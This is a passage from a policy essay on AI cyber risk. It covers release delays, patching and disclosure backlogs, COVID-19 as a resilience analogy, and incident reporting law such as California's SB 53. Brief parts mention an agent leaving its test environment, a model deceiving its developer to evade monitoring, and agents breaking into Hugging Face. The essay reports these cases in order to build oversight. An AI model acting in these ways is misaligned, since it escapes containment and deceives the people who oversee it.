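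Delay can also create a false sense of security. A hospital director who hears that the government has blocked a dangerous AI model may postpone an expensive upgrade. In the model used here, lengthening the buffer from 5 to 11 months increases exposure if defenders become more than 2.2 times slower. For example, if the time they take to halve exposure rises from 4 months to 10, an 11-month buffer leaves 47% exposed, compared with 42% after five months of urgent work. The known reactions to Glasswing suggest the opposite effect. Anthropic reports that the project prompted outside organizations to scan their own code with public models, though those organizations probably already took security seriously.

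Temporary rules may also become permanent. Anthropic described Glasswing as a window of time, but on 6 October it announced that members would move into a three-tier verification program covering its current and future models. The program is a sensible way to admit more defenders, but Anthropic will still decide who counts as one. Outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI chose Astra's first testers fairly, because they do not know who the testers were.

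Governments could go further. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, much as drug companies do with medicines. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if civilian agencies lack the capacity to respond to new threats, intelligence agencies or the military may take over, evaluate models in secret and leave companies and the public few ways to object. The June order lasted only 18 days, but future models will seem to justify more pauses.

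An expiry date would help keep a delay temporary. Officials who wanted to extend the delay could be required to publish evidence that attackers still lacked a comparable model and that defenders were making progress. If an equivalent open-weight model had appeared, the restriction would mostly burden people who obey it. If defenders had done nothing with the first six months, officials would need to explain what would change in the next six.

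## Will defenses be adopted in time?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly. If they are right, hospitals, utilities and local governments will also adopt AI defenses slowly, which gives critics an objection that accepts everything the two say about diffusion:

1. Organizations take years to absorb a new technology because they have to buy it, train staff and change their routines.
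2. Defensive AI is a new technology too.
3. An attacker can skip most of those steps.
4. After each new capability appears, attackers will therefore have it for some time before most defenders can respond.

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept step 3 and write that stronger defenses will require investment and planning. Attackers face delays too, since a ransomware gang also has limited staff and needs reliable tools. But the danger lasts from when the first gang adopts those tools until the last hospital has protected itself, so average adoption speeds understate the problem.

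### How fast organizations fix known flaws

Patching records show how quickly defenders act when nobody doubts the danger. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of software flaws that attackers have already used. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes an analysis by the security company Qualys of more than a billion anonymized repair records for these flaws. Qualys counted how many instances of each flaw were still unfixed at weekly intervals after CISA listed it. Verizon used the results in its annual report on data breaches.

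| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances still open 28 days after listing | 27% | 35% | Abbasi |
| Instances fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% | Abbasi |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days | SecurityWeek |
| Share of listed flaws that organizations patched | 38% | 26% | SecurityWeek |
| Breaches that began with an exploited flaw, where the entry point is known (years ending in October) | 20% | 31% | CyberScoop |

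Every measure got worse in 2025, mainly because the median organization had 50% more listed flaws to patch than the year before. Qualys found that the median time from detecting an instance of a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. The table's figure of 43 days is much longer, probably because it runs until an organization has repaired every affected system. About 47 million instances, or 9%, had no near-term prospect of repair.

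Abbasi concludes that repair by people has reached a limit that more staff and better tools cannot overcome, but his own figures leave room for doubt. Over the four years ending in 2025, the number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million, while those still open after 28 days rose from 31 million to 184 million. The number that organizations closed within 28 days therefore rose about ninefold, from about 38 million to about 343 million. Some of this growth may reflect Qualys scanning more machines. Qualys sells the automated repair that Abbasi recommends.

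Attackers can move much faster than this. According to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), Verizon found that AI has helped cut the time attackers need to compromise a system from months to hours. Most attackers may not move as fast as they now can. But CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so an organization that needs 43 days to patch a listed flaw is exposed to a known attack for that whole time.

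These figures do not compare large companies with poorly funded public bodies. Abbasi reports that a minority of organizations consistently do better because they predict which flaws attackers will use and patch them before CISA lists them. That takes skilled staff, which a small-town government may not have. The records also come only from organizations that scan for flaws, so a clinic that never scans would not appear in them. The gap between large companies and poorly funded public bodies is probably wide, given the low compliance among Australian government entities, but measuring it would require separate repair curves for each sector and size of organization.

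Verizon's breach data also end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they show how defenders coped before AI began finding flaws in very large numbers.

### The discovery backlog

After AI finds a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it. The maintainer then has to write and test a fix, and every user has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than these later steps.

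Anthropic's dashboard of open-source flaws shows delays in both reporting and patching. By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 findings from this review had been sent to maintainers. Anthropic attributes delays in reporting confirmed flaws to limited capacity. Maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of all the reports they received, including those sent without outside review, but had patched only 12%. Since late May, they had received about 650 reports a month and produced about 100 patches a month.

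Suppose a software team receives reports of 100 flaws a month and fixes them all. If AI raises the number of reports to 1,100 a month and the team doubles its fixes to 200, the backlog grows by 900 flaws a month.

| Months after the change | Flaws found | Flaws fixed | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 200 | 900 |
| 6 | 6,600 | 1,200 | 5,400 |
| 12 | 13,200 | 2,400 | 10,800 |

The team works twice as fast as before but fixes only 18% of the flaws reported to it. Many of these flaws have been in the code for years, so the surge in discoveries may end once AI has found most of them. But if discoveries fell back to 100 a month after six months, the team would need another 54 months to clear the backlog.

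The team could reduce the danger much sooner by fixing the worst flaws first. In Anthropic's May figures, Mythos Preview rated 27% of its open-source findings as high or critical in severity, and reviewers confirmed that rating for 62% of those they checked. At the same rates, about 185 of the 1,100 monthly discoveries would be confirmed as serious, which is just within the team's capacity. But identifying those flaws is difficult because checking also takes skilled people.

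Bad reports use up the same people's time. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that until a few months earlier, AI-generated reports were mostly "unwanted slop" that took much less work to produce than to answer. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares this to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because the number of reports is growing while repair work is not getting more productive. It links the backlog to the closure of programs that paid outsiders for reports, including one run by the open-source project cURL. Mozilla reduced the number of bad reports with software that makes the AI reproduce each flaw in a test before reporting it.

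Outsiders have questioned what Anthropic's figures show. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. VulnCheck found patches that appeared to predate Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL flaw that another group, AISLE, had already found and fixed. Anthropic's scans may therefore have led to fewer repairs than the dashboard counts.

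Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May: maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day disclosure period, some fixes had probably gone uncounted, and open-source maintainers were overloaded. The first reason has since weakened. Even if all 629 patches counted by November had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later.

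### Where the 1,000% figure comes from

In its executive summary, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) credits new AI models with a sudden rise of "over 1000%" in the flaws discovered in certain critical programs. The summary cites no source for this figure.

The claim probably comes from Anthropic's May update, published three days after the Singapore meeting ended and about two months before the report. According to the update, several Glasswing partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast, and Mozilla found over ten times more flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview than in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* puts the Firefox 148 count at 22. Going from 22 to 271 is an increase of about 1,130%, which fits the claim, whereas a tenfold rate is an increase of only 900%.

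The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison. The software developer Simon Willison transcribed the monthly Firefox figures below from Mozilla's chart.

| Comparison | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found with Claude, Firefox 148 and 150 | 22 | 271 | 1,130% |
| All Firefox security fixes, 2025 monthly average and April 2026 | 21.5 | 423 | 1,870% |
| All Firefox security fixes, March and April 2026 | 76 | 423 | 460% |

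A broader count gives a smaller increase. Epoch AI tracked high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major organizations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. These organizations published more than 3.5 times as many in June 2026 as in any month before the Mythos announcement. The count excludes unpublished flaws, and Epoch AI notes that some of the rise may come from greater interest in looking for flaws.

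The Singapore figure is therefore plausible for Firefox but is weak evidence about software in general. It also overstates the new model's contribution, because Mozilla improved its methods between the two Firefox scans.

Mozilla kept up with its own surge. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort, which Mozilla says involved long days. Two volunteers who maintain a software library could face a similar surge with nobody to help them. Even if they keep up, every hospital that uses the library still has another update to install.

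### Why defenders underinvest

Much of the cost of an attack falls on people outside the organization that could have prevented it. Suppose a hospital could spend $200,000 a year on security and lower its annual risk of a serious attack by 10 percentage points. An attack would cost the hospital $1 million and cost patients and neighboring hospitals another $4 million. The spending would prevent an expected $500,000 of harm a year, but only $100,000 of that would be the hospital's own loss, so a director who considers only the hospital's finances would decline.

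Tight budgets and old equipment slow the adoption of defenses. Replacing a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software costs a hospital far more than installing a patch. Software companies also have less reason to prevent mistakes because their licences often exclude liability for the damage.

A government could correct these incentives with subsidies or rules, but Kapoor and Narayanan think governments find it easier to restrict AI companies. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they attribute this mainly to the number of people who have to act. To build resilience, legislators must provide money, agencies must work together, and someone must get warnings and advice to thousands of local organizations. They think the US government does this poorly after decades of accumulating procedures and points at which someone can block a decision. A restriction may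 need only an executive branch decision. They also call restrictions "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk.

The events of 2026 fit this explanation. The Commerce Department cut off Fable 5 with one letter, while Leicht and Phillips-Robins judged in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill that year. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that even measures with support from both sides of the AI debate, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, had led to no concrete federal action by May. The only step they could cite toward better coordination against cyber risks was a letter of recommendations from members of Congress.

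Their explanation also weakens the practical case for resilience. If the US government cannot organize broad defenses, a policy that depends on them may fail even if it is good in principle. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that better policymaking is hard but worth the effort, since society will need it for later technologies too. That is a good reason to begin, but the effort would do little to protect a hospital attacked next year.

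As a smaller first step, Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that the government expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body with the most AI expertise, before the next crisis. Officials who can test a model and help defenders respond have alternatives to banning it.

### How to speed up protection

A hospital can benefit from defensive AI without using AI itself. If its software vendor uses AI to find and fix flaws, the hospital only has to install the update. The objection that defenses will spread too slowly is therefore weaker where a few capable suppliers can protect many customers, but it remains strong where each organization must do the work itself.

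Automatic updates do the most to reduce customers' delay in installing fixes. In the Cyentia data described earlier, organizations patched Google and Microsoft products far faster than Linux and SAP. Automatic updating probably explains part of that difference, though the products also differ in other ways. Automatic updating works less well for medical and industrial equipment, whose owners may need to test each change before they can safely use the equipment again.

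AI can also help write the patches. The companies that used Claude Opus 4.7 to repair their software moved faster than open-source projects, and Anthropic attributes this largely to the companies working on their own code. An open-source fix usually has to go through volunteers and a disclosure process first. Mozilla, which has used these tools more than most, still finds that every bug needs "care and attention" to fix properly. AI-written patches therefore let each person fix more bugs, but someone still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else.

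Suppliers can sometimes block a whole class of attacks at once. After researchers repeatedly escaped one of Firefox's protective barriers by altering the same kind of internal object, Mozilla locked those objects by default. When it later set AI models to attack the browser, Mozilla found in its logs that they had tried this route many times and that the change had stopped them. A cloud provider can similarly make strong security settings the default for all its customers. Anthropic recommends secure defaults, multi-factor authentication and detailed logs partly because they help even when a patch arrives late.

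Public money could pay for work that no single customer has reason to fund. Paying a few full-time maintainers of a widely used software library would help every hospital that depends on it, and Mozilla's experience suggests that enough staff can keep up with a surge. Kapoor and Narayanan would also fund AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and small governments, and rewards for people who report flaws in products made outside the technology industry. No trial has yet shown how much protection this spending provides.

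Legal duties can change what vendors do. Arora and colleagues found that vendors patched faster after public disclosure, which suggests that they respond to pressure. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 goes further by requiring manufacturers of connected products to deal with flaws and provide security updates for a set support period. Most of its duties have yet to take effect, so nobody knows how well they will work. Rules for the organizations that use the software are less promising without funding, since most of the Australian government entities mentioned above fell short of mandatory practices.

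Relying on central suppliers brings back some of the dependence on a few firms that supporters of resilience want to avoid. The central distribution that delivers good updates quickly also spread CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. A supplier can limit this risk by sending each update to a small share of machines first and continuing only if they keep working. The other machines stay exposed during the wait, so a supplier might wait a day for a routine update but only an hour for a fix to a flaw that attackers are already using.

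## What did COVID-19 show about resilience to a fast, new threat?

When a new disease appears, no one has a fix ready to distribute. The COVID-19 pandemic tested how fast societies could develop and deliver defenses. Few countries kept the virus out for long, so most had to absorb the shock and recover.

### From the first reports to the first vaccines

Most of the events up to March in this table come from the World Health Organization's dated record of its response (WHO 2020).

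| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's office in China picks up a report of viral pneumonia in Wuhan |
| 10 January 2020 | Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University in Shanghai shares the first genome sequence |
| 13 January | WHO publishes a laboratory protocol for a test; Thailand reports the first case outside China |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency, with 98 cases and no deaths outside China |
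| February | The US sends its laboratories test kits, some of which fail |
| 24 February | Experts returning from China warn that much of the world is not ready |
| 27 February | WHO advises health workers on using protective equipment during a global shortage |
| 3 March | WHO asks manufacturers to make 40% more protective equipment |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 2 December | The UK authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
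| 8 December | A patient receives the first vaccine dose outside a clinical trial |

Researchers had the virus's genome, which they needed to start on tests and vaccines, only ten days after the first reports of COVID-19, according to the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) usually develops tests for new diseases and distributes them to public health laboratories, but some of those laboratories could not get the COVID-19 kits to work reliably. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal review showed that CDC officials had known about a high failure rate and sent the kits anyway.

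The US health department's Office of Inspector General blamed poor preparation for the failure of the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit. It found in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) that the lead laboratory had few resources and no written procedures for developing a kit. The CDC still produced a working test within two months of the virus's genome being published. But the CDC was a single point of failure for the laboratories that relied on it in the weeks when testing could have done the most good.

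The nearly six weeks between the emergency declaration and 11 March were much like Toner's adaptation buffer. On 4 February, when only 176 cases were known outside China, WHO's director-general told governments that they had "a window of opportunity". By 11 March WHO was deploring "alarming levels of inaction". That was enough time to order masks and expand testing, but far too little to develop a vaccine.

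### Deaths, and deaths averted

Researchers usually measure the pandemic's toll in excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what past trends would predict. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* puts them at 5.89 million in 2020 (95% interval 5.48 to 6.44 million) and 9.97 million in 2021 (9.26 to 10.9 million). *Force majeure impact on citizen science* reports that WHO estimated 14.91 million for the two years together. That was 9.49 million more than countries had officially attributed to COVID-19, so the official counts covered a little over a third of WHO's estimate.

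*Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths (13.7 to 15.9 million) in their first year. The estimate comes from a model fitted to official death counts, which missed many deaths, so the real number may be higher. But it could also be lower, because without vaccines, people might have kept their distance for longer.

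More people died of COVID-19 in 2021, when vaccines existed, than in 2020. The vaccines came less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, but supply shortfalls caused vaccination programs to miss international targets of 20% and 40% coverage by the end of 2021. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention and diffusion applies here too, because a defense protects people only after it reaches them.

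Outcomes also varied widely between countries. Bulgaria had about 521 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, the highest rate of any country. Seven countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected: Taiwan, Mongolia, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Antigua and Barbuda, and Barbados. Six of the seven are islands, which can control arrivals more easily. New Zealand closed its border early and held the virus back until most adults were vaccinated. That is evidence for combining a temporary barrier with work on defenses rather than relying on either alone.

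### What the preparedness scores predicted

The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for epidemics, appeared in October 2019, weeks before the outbreak. It ranked the United States first. If the Index measured readiness well, countries with higher scores should have had fewer deaths.

In early comparisons, countries that scored better on health security did not have fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on these two measures with their deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlations were weak and positive, at 0.31 for the Index and 0.37 for the Joint External Evaluation, so countries with better scores tended, if anything, to have more deaths.

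Official death counts can produce this result even when preparation works. Suppose a well-prepared country loses 100 people per million and records 90 of those deaths, while a poorly prepared one loses 200 and records 60. The well-prepared country appears to have done 50% worse, although its real death rate is half as high. Age has a similar effect, because wealthy countries tend to score well but also have more elderly people, who were more likely to die from the virus.

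*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for both problems and for national income. The table gives its results 300 days after each country's first case.

| Death rate used | Difference for each 10% on the Index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 3% higher | 7% lower to 14% higher |
| Adjusted for missing deaths | 7% lower | 17% lower to 4% higher |
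| Adjusted for missing deaths and age | 10% lower | 20% lower to no difference |

At 100 days the fully adjusted difference was larger, at 16%, so preparation seems to have helped most at the start.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that, among major EU countries and the UK, those with higher scores on the index tended to have higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52) but lower ones by July 2021 (−0.55). Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attribute much of the apparent link between high scores and high death rates to misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks in highly developed countries.

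The Index therefore looks better than it did in 2020, but the evidence for it is still modest. The fully adjusted interval at 300 days reaches zero. Researchers also chose their adjustments after the surprising result was public, which makes it easier to settle on a method that gives the expected answer.

Anyone scoring a society's readiness for AI harms, as Gandhi and colleagues have begun to do, will face the same problems. A country that records AI incidents carefully will seem to suffer more of them. A highly digitized country has more systems to attack, much as a country with an older population had more people at risk from COVID-19. Researchers should decide how to adjust for reporting and exposure before a crisis, and then wait longer than a few months to judge the result. Even a valid score would measure only a country's capacity, and the top-ranked country sent out a faulty test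 despite having the scientists and laboratories it needed.

### Two readings of the record

People who favor resilience can point to the speed of the scientific response. By late January 2021, according to WHO, researchers had 63 candidate vaccines in clinical trials and 173 at earlier stages. Some of the first vaccines built on decades of work on mRNA. Supply chains also adjusted, and in most countries food, electricity and hospital care remained available through the worst months. Resilience is supposed to work without a plan for the specific threat, and no government had planned for this exact virus.

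The pandemic can also be read as a failure of resilience. About 15 million people died, many of them after governments had received clear warnings. Societies kept working, but they suffered severe harm. Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO* cites estimates that about 80% of the world's children were out of school at some point, and that lost economic output could exceed $50 trillion between 2020 and 2030.

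Each reading is accurate about a different part of resilience. Countries recovered better than many people feared in March 2020. They were much worse at absorbing the first shock, and they have adapted poorly since.

### Preparedness since the pandemic

In May 2026 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018, concluded that the world was "not safer from pandemics". The Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) reports that development aid has fallen to levels last seen in 2009. In the later mpox emergency, vaccines took about two years to reach the affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19. The Board asked governments to create a permanent body to monitor pandemic risk, since its mandate ends this year.

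Business Standard describes a cycle in which governments spend on preparedness just after a crisis, then cut back as memories fade. This cycle is a serious problem for any strategy that depends on steady spending before harm occurs.

International commitments on pandemic preparedness have consisted more of words than of action. In *The power to lead for a safer world* (2025), the Independent Panel judged that a 2023 UN declaration had brought "not enough material progress". The General Assembly adopted another declaration on 12 October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against. Cullinan (2026), in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*, reports that the new declaration acknowledges a funding gap of about $15 billion a year, but that a civil society alliance found few measurable or time-bound commitments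 in it.

Closing that gap for a hundred years would cost $1.5 trillion. Ignoring inflation and interest, the spending would pay for itself if it cut the cost of a single $50 trillion pandemic by 3%. Governments have still not provided the money, even though they have just been through the kind of pandemic it is meant to prevent.

Treaty work has also stalled. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, the main dispute is that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, while developing countries fear that they would then share their data with no guarantee of getting the vaccines. In WHO's *Member States reiterate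 commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), published on 13 November, the target for finishing the annex was May 2027. Countries that share warnings about AI threats may similarly demand access to the best defensive models.

### How people have used COVID-19 in the AI debate

The most widely discussed comparison came from Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared the moment to February 2020, when most people still thought that talk of a pandemic was overblown. He advised people to adapt early by using the best models every day and building up savings. This is sensible personal advice, but private preparation would not secure hospitals or power grids.

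Chilson and Frazier (2026), in an article also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, replied that this was the only thing Shumer had got right. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, disputed the comparison. It is weakest for jobs, Shumer's main subject, because people have to decide to adopt AI, while a virus spreads without anyone's decision. The comparison fits misuse better, since victims do not choose to be attacked.

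*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a forum post from the pandemic's early months, uses COVID-19 to predict how institutions would respond to more powerful AI. It considers a "slow takeoff", in which AI becomes extremely capable gradually enough for people to have past experience, warning signs and time to agree on the problem. The post argues that governments had all of these before COVID-19 and used them poorly. They failed to apply the lessons of SARS, an earlier coronavirus epidemic, and many wasted February 2020.

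Experts had warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, so COVID-19 gives little reason to expect that time alone will produce preparation. Only 30 days separated the first reports from the emergency declaration, which is more like a sudden takeoff than a slow one. One could object that institutions might do better with several years, but the years of warnings before 2020 are the fairer comparison. A later post, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, treats the whole pandemic as a guide to how humanity responds to crises, though one event is a small sample for such a general prediction.

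### Where the comparison breaks down

COVID-19 killed roughly 0.2% of the world's population in two years. Nurses, drivers and power engineers mostly kept going to work because the danger to each of them was fairly small. The pandemic therefore shows little about whether societies could withstand a disease ten times as deadly, or any other harm that would keep those workers at home.

The world also faced one main threat, so scientists everywhere could work on the same genome and factories could make the same masks. AI could bring new cyberattacks, fraud and biological risks in the same year, each needing different experts and equipment. General preparations, such as spare hospital capacity and well-staffed agencies, would help with all of them, unlike a response that puts everyone on a single problem.

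The virus evolved, but unlike human attackers, it could not study a country's defenses and go around them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 hospitals have good computer security and criminals attack 20 hospitals a year. About two of those attacks would hit the poorly protected hospitals if the criminals chose at random, but all 20 would if they looked for weak targets first. Vaccinated people also protect their neighbors by leaving the virus fewer people to infect, whereas criminals who find one hospital well defended may attack the one next door.

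The comparison with COVID-19 may be too pessimistic for cyberattacks, because software patches can reach users faster than vaccines can. It fits best for a biological attack planned with AI's help, which would also call for tests, masks and vaccines. But an attacker could release a pathogen in several countries at once, leaving them without the weeks of warning that most governments had in early 2020.

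## How can reporting and monitoring reduce uncertainty about AI risk?

Health authorities could track COVID-19 through tests and death records, even though official counts missed many deaths. Governments have far less evidence about harm from AI, because a few companies hold most of it and have little obligation to share it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to treat better evidence as a goal in its own right.

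"AI as Normal Technology" argues that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are unreliable. But a government can still use reporting and monitoring to find out what criminals do with AI today, which products fail and which defenses work.

Suppose a government is considering a $10 million program to protect clinics from a new kind of AI-assisted fraud. The program would prevent $50 million of losses if criminals are using the technique and nothing if they are not. Officials guess that there is a 10% chance they are. At those odds, the program would prevent an average of $5 million of losses, which is less than it costs. But if a reporting system reliably showed whether criminals were using the technique, the government could pay for the program only if they were, for an average gain of 10% × ($50 million − $10 million), or $4 million. It should therefore be willing to spend up to $4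 million to find out. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust the 10%, but the same reasoning works with other figures, as long as the evidence could change the decision.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund more research on what people do with AI after its release. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that safety research focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and they see "a striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. Laboratory tests can show that a model writes convincing phishing emails, but not whether criminals use it for that. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund adversarial collaborations, in which researchers with opposing views work on a study together.

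They next recommend monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, which may require new laws. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points out that testing before release is not enough, because a developer cannot predict every way users will make a finished model more capable with extra computing time or other software. In the fall of 2025, for example, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

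Policymakers can also tell researchers which kinds of evidence they would act on. Several have done so by endorsing the marginal-risk approach to open-weight models.

Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor would judge every AI policy partly by what it reveals about risk. They acknowledge that this doesn't settle the dispute over open release. Open-weight models let outsiders do more research on risks, while hosted models make misuse easier to observe. The June order against Anthropic also prevented anyone outside the company from testing Fable 5's safeguards while the model was offline.

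### How aviation learns from its failures

Designers of AI reporting systems often take aviation as their model. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits much of aviation's safety record to the habit of recording and analyzing failures.

In the United States, aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates and publishes recommendations. A separate, voluntary system collects near misses and other hazards. NASA, the US space agency, has run this Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It works in four steps:

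1. **Trigger.** A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic notices something unsafe, such as two planes passing too close together. Nobody needs to have suffered harm.
2. **Recipient.** The report goes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation.
3. **Protection.** NASA removes the reporter's identity. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.
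4. **Lessons.** NASA's analysts look for patterns, alert the people who can remove a hazard, and publish a newsletter and a searchable database.

If the reporting system counted near misses, an AI company would have to make similar reports when an agent left its test environment and the company stopped it before it did any damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and treats whether to count near misses as one of several design choices. Others include whether a regulator or another agency runs the system, and how to combine mandatory and voluntary reports.

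Incident reporting is harder for AI than for aviation because AI failures have less in common. McGregor contrasts a camera that mistakes the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a license plate with criminals who use a false face to get past a bank's identity check. A fix for one would do nothing for the other. Aviation's protections for people who report incidents also work less well for AI. A pilot mainly fears losing a license, which the FAA can promise not to take away, but an AI company also fears lawsuits from the people it harmed.

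### The AI Incident Database

McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018 to give AI a similar collective memory. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the database valuable, but point out that its entries come from news reports, which cover a biased sample of incidents.

Suppose criminals make 100 deepfake videos of celebrities and defraud 5,000 small businesses with AI-written emails. If journalists cover half of the videos but only 1% of the frauds, a database built from their coverage will contain 50 of each. It would be useful as a catalog of the ways AI can fail, but a government that used it to divide a budget would badly underestimate the fraud.

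McGregor hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records, but after eight years few have, which he blames on liability. Engineers need frank internal accounts of what went wrong to prevent a repeat, but an injured person's lawyer would want to show those accounts to a jury. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending, so companies have more reason to avoid creating such records.

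He advises governments to start with security incidents, since companies already share information about software flaws and the politics are easier. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define the main terms and create a path to federal reporting. Starting with security makes sense, but it would leave out many harms that don't involve attacks.

AI companies exchange some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The agreement may help one developer block an attack that another has seen, but it does not entitle hospitals or the public to a warning.

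### California's reporting law

California was the first US state to require reports from frontier AI developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework.

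A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
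- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers that fail to report face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center runs a confidential reporting portal that the public can also use.

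The triggers leave out much of what defenders would want to know. If criminals stole the weights of a frontier model, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft under the first trigger until it led to death or injury. By then it might be too late to prepare. Legislators narrowed the bill in this way, limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Even so, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that the law made developers prepare for hypothetical risks, as Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported.

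California's SB 53 had its first public test in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A state official told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026). At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. California appears not to have published how many reports it has received. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized annual summaries from 1 January 2027.

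Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that the fourth trigger puts investigation and reporting in the wrong order. The report is supposed to start an investigation, but a developer often cannot tell whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an event shows greater risk, until someone has investigated. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced biological or cyber abilities, or expose a failure of safeguards. Developers could send a short notice first and the details later, so that engineers can deal with the emergency.

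Requiring developers to report a wider range of events would produce more reports of little value, and a small state office might miss the important ones. But the additional reports would take developers little work, because SB 53 requires only the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

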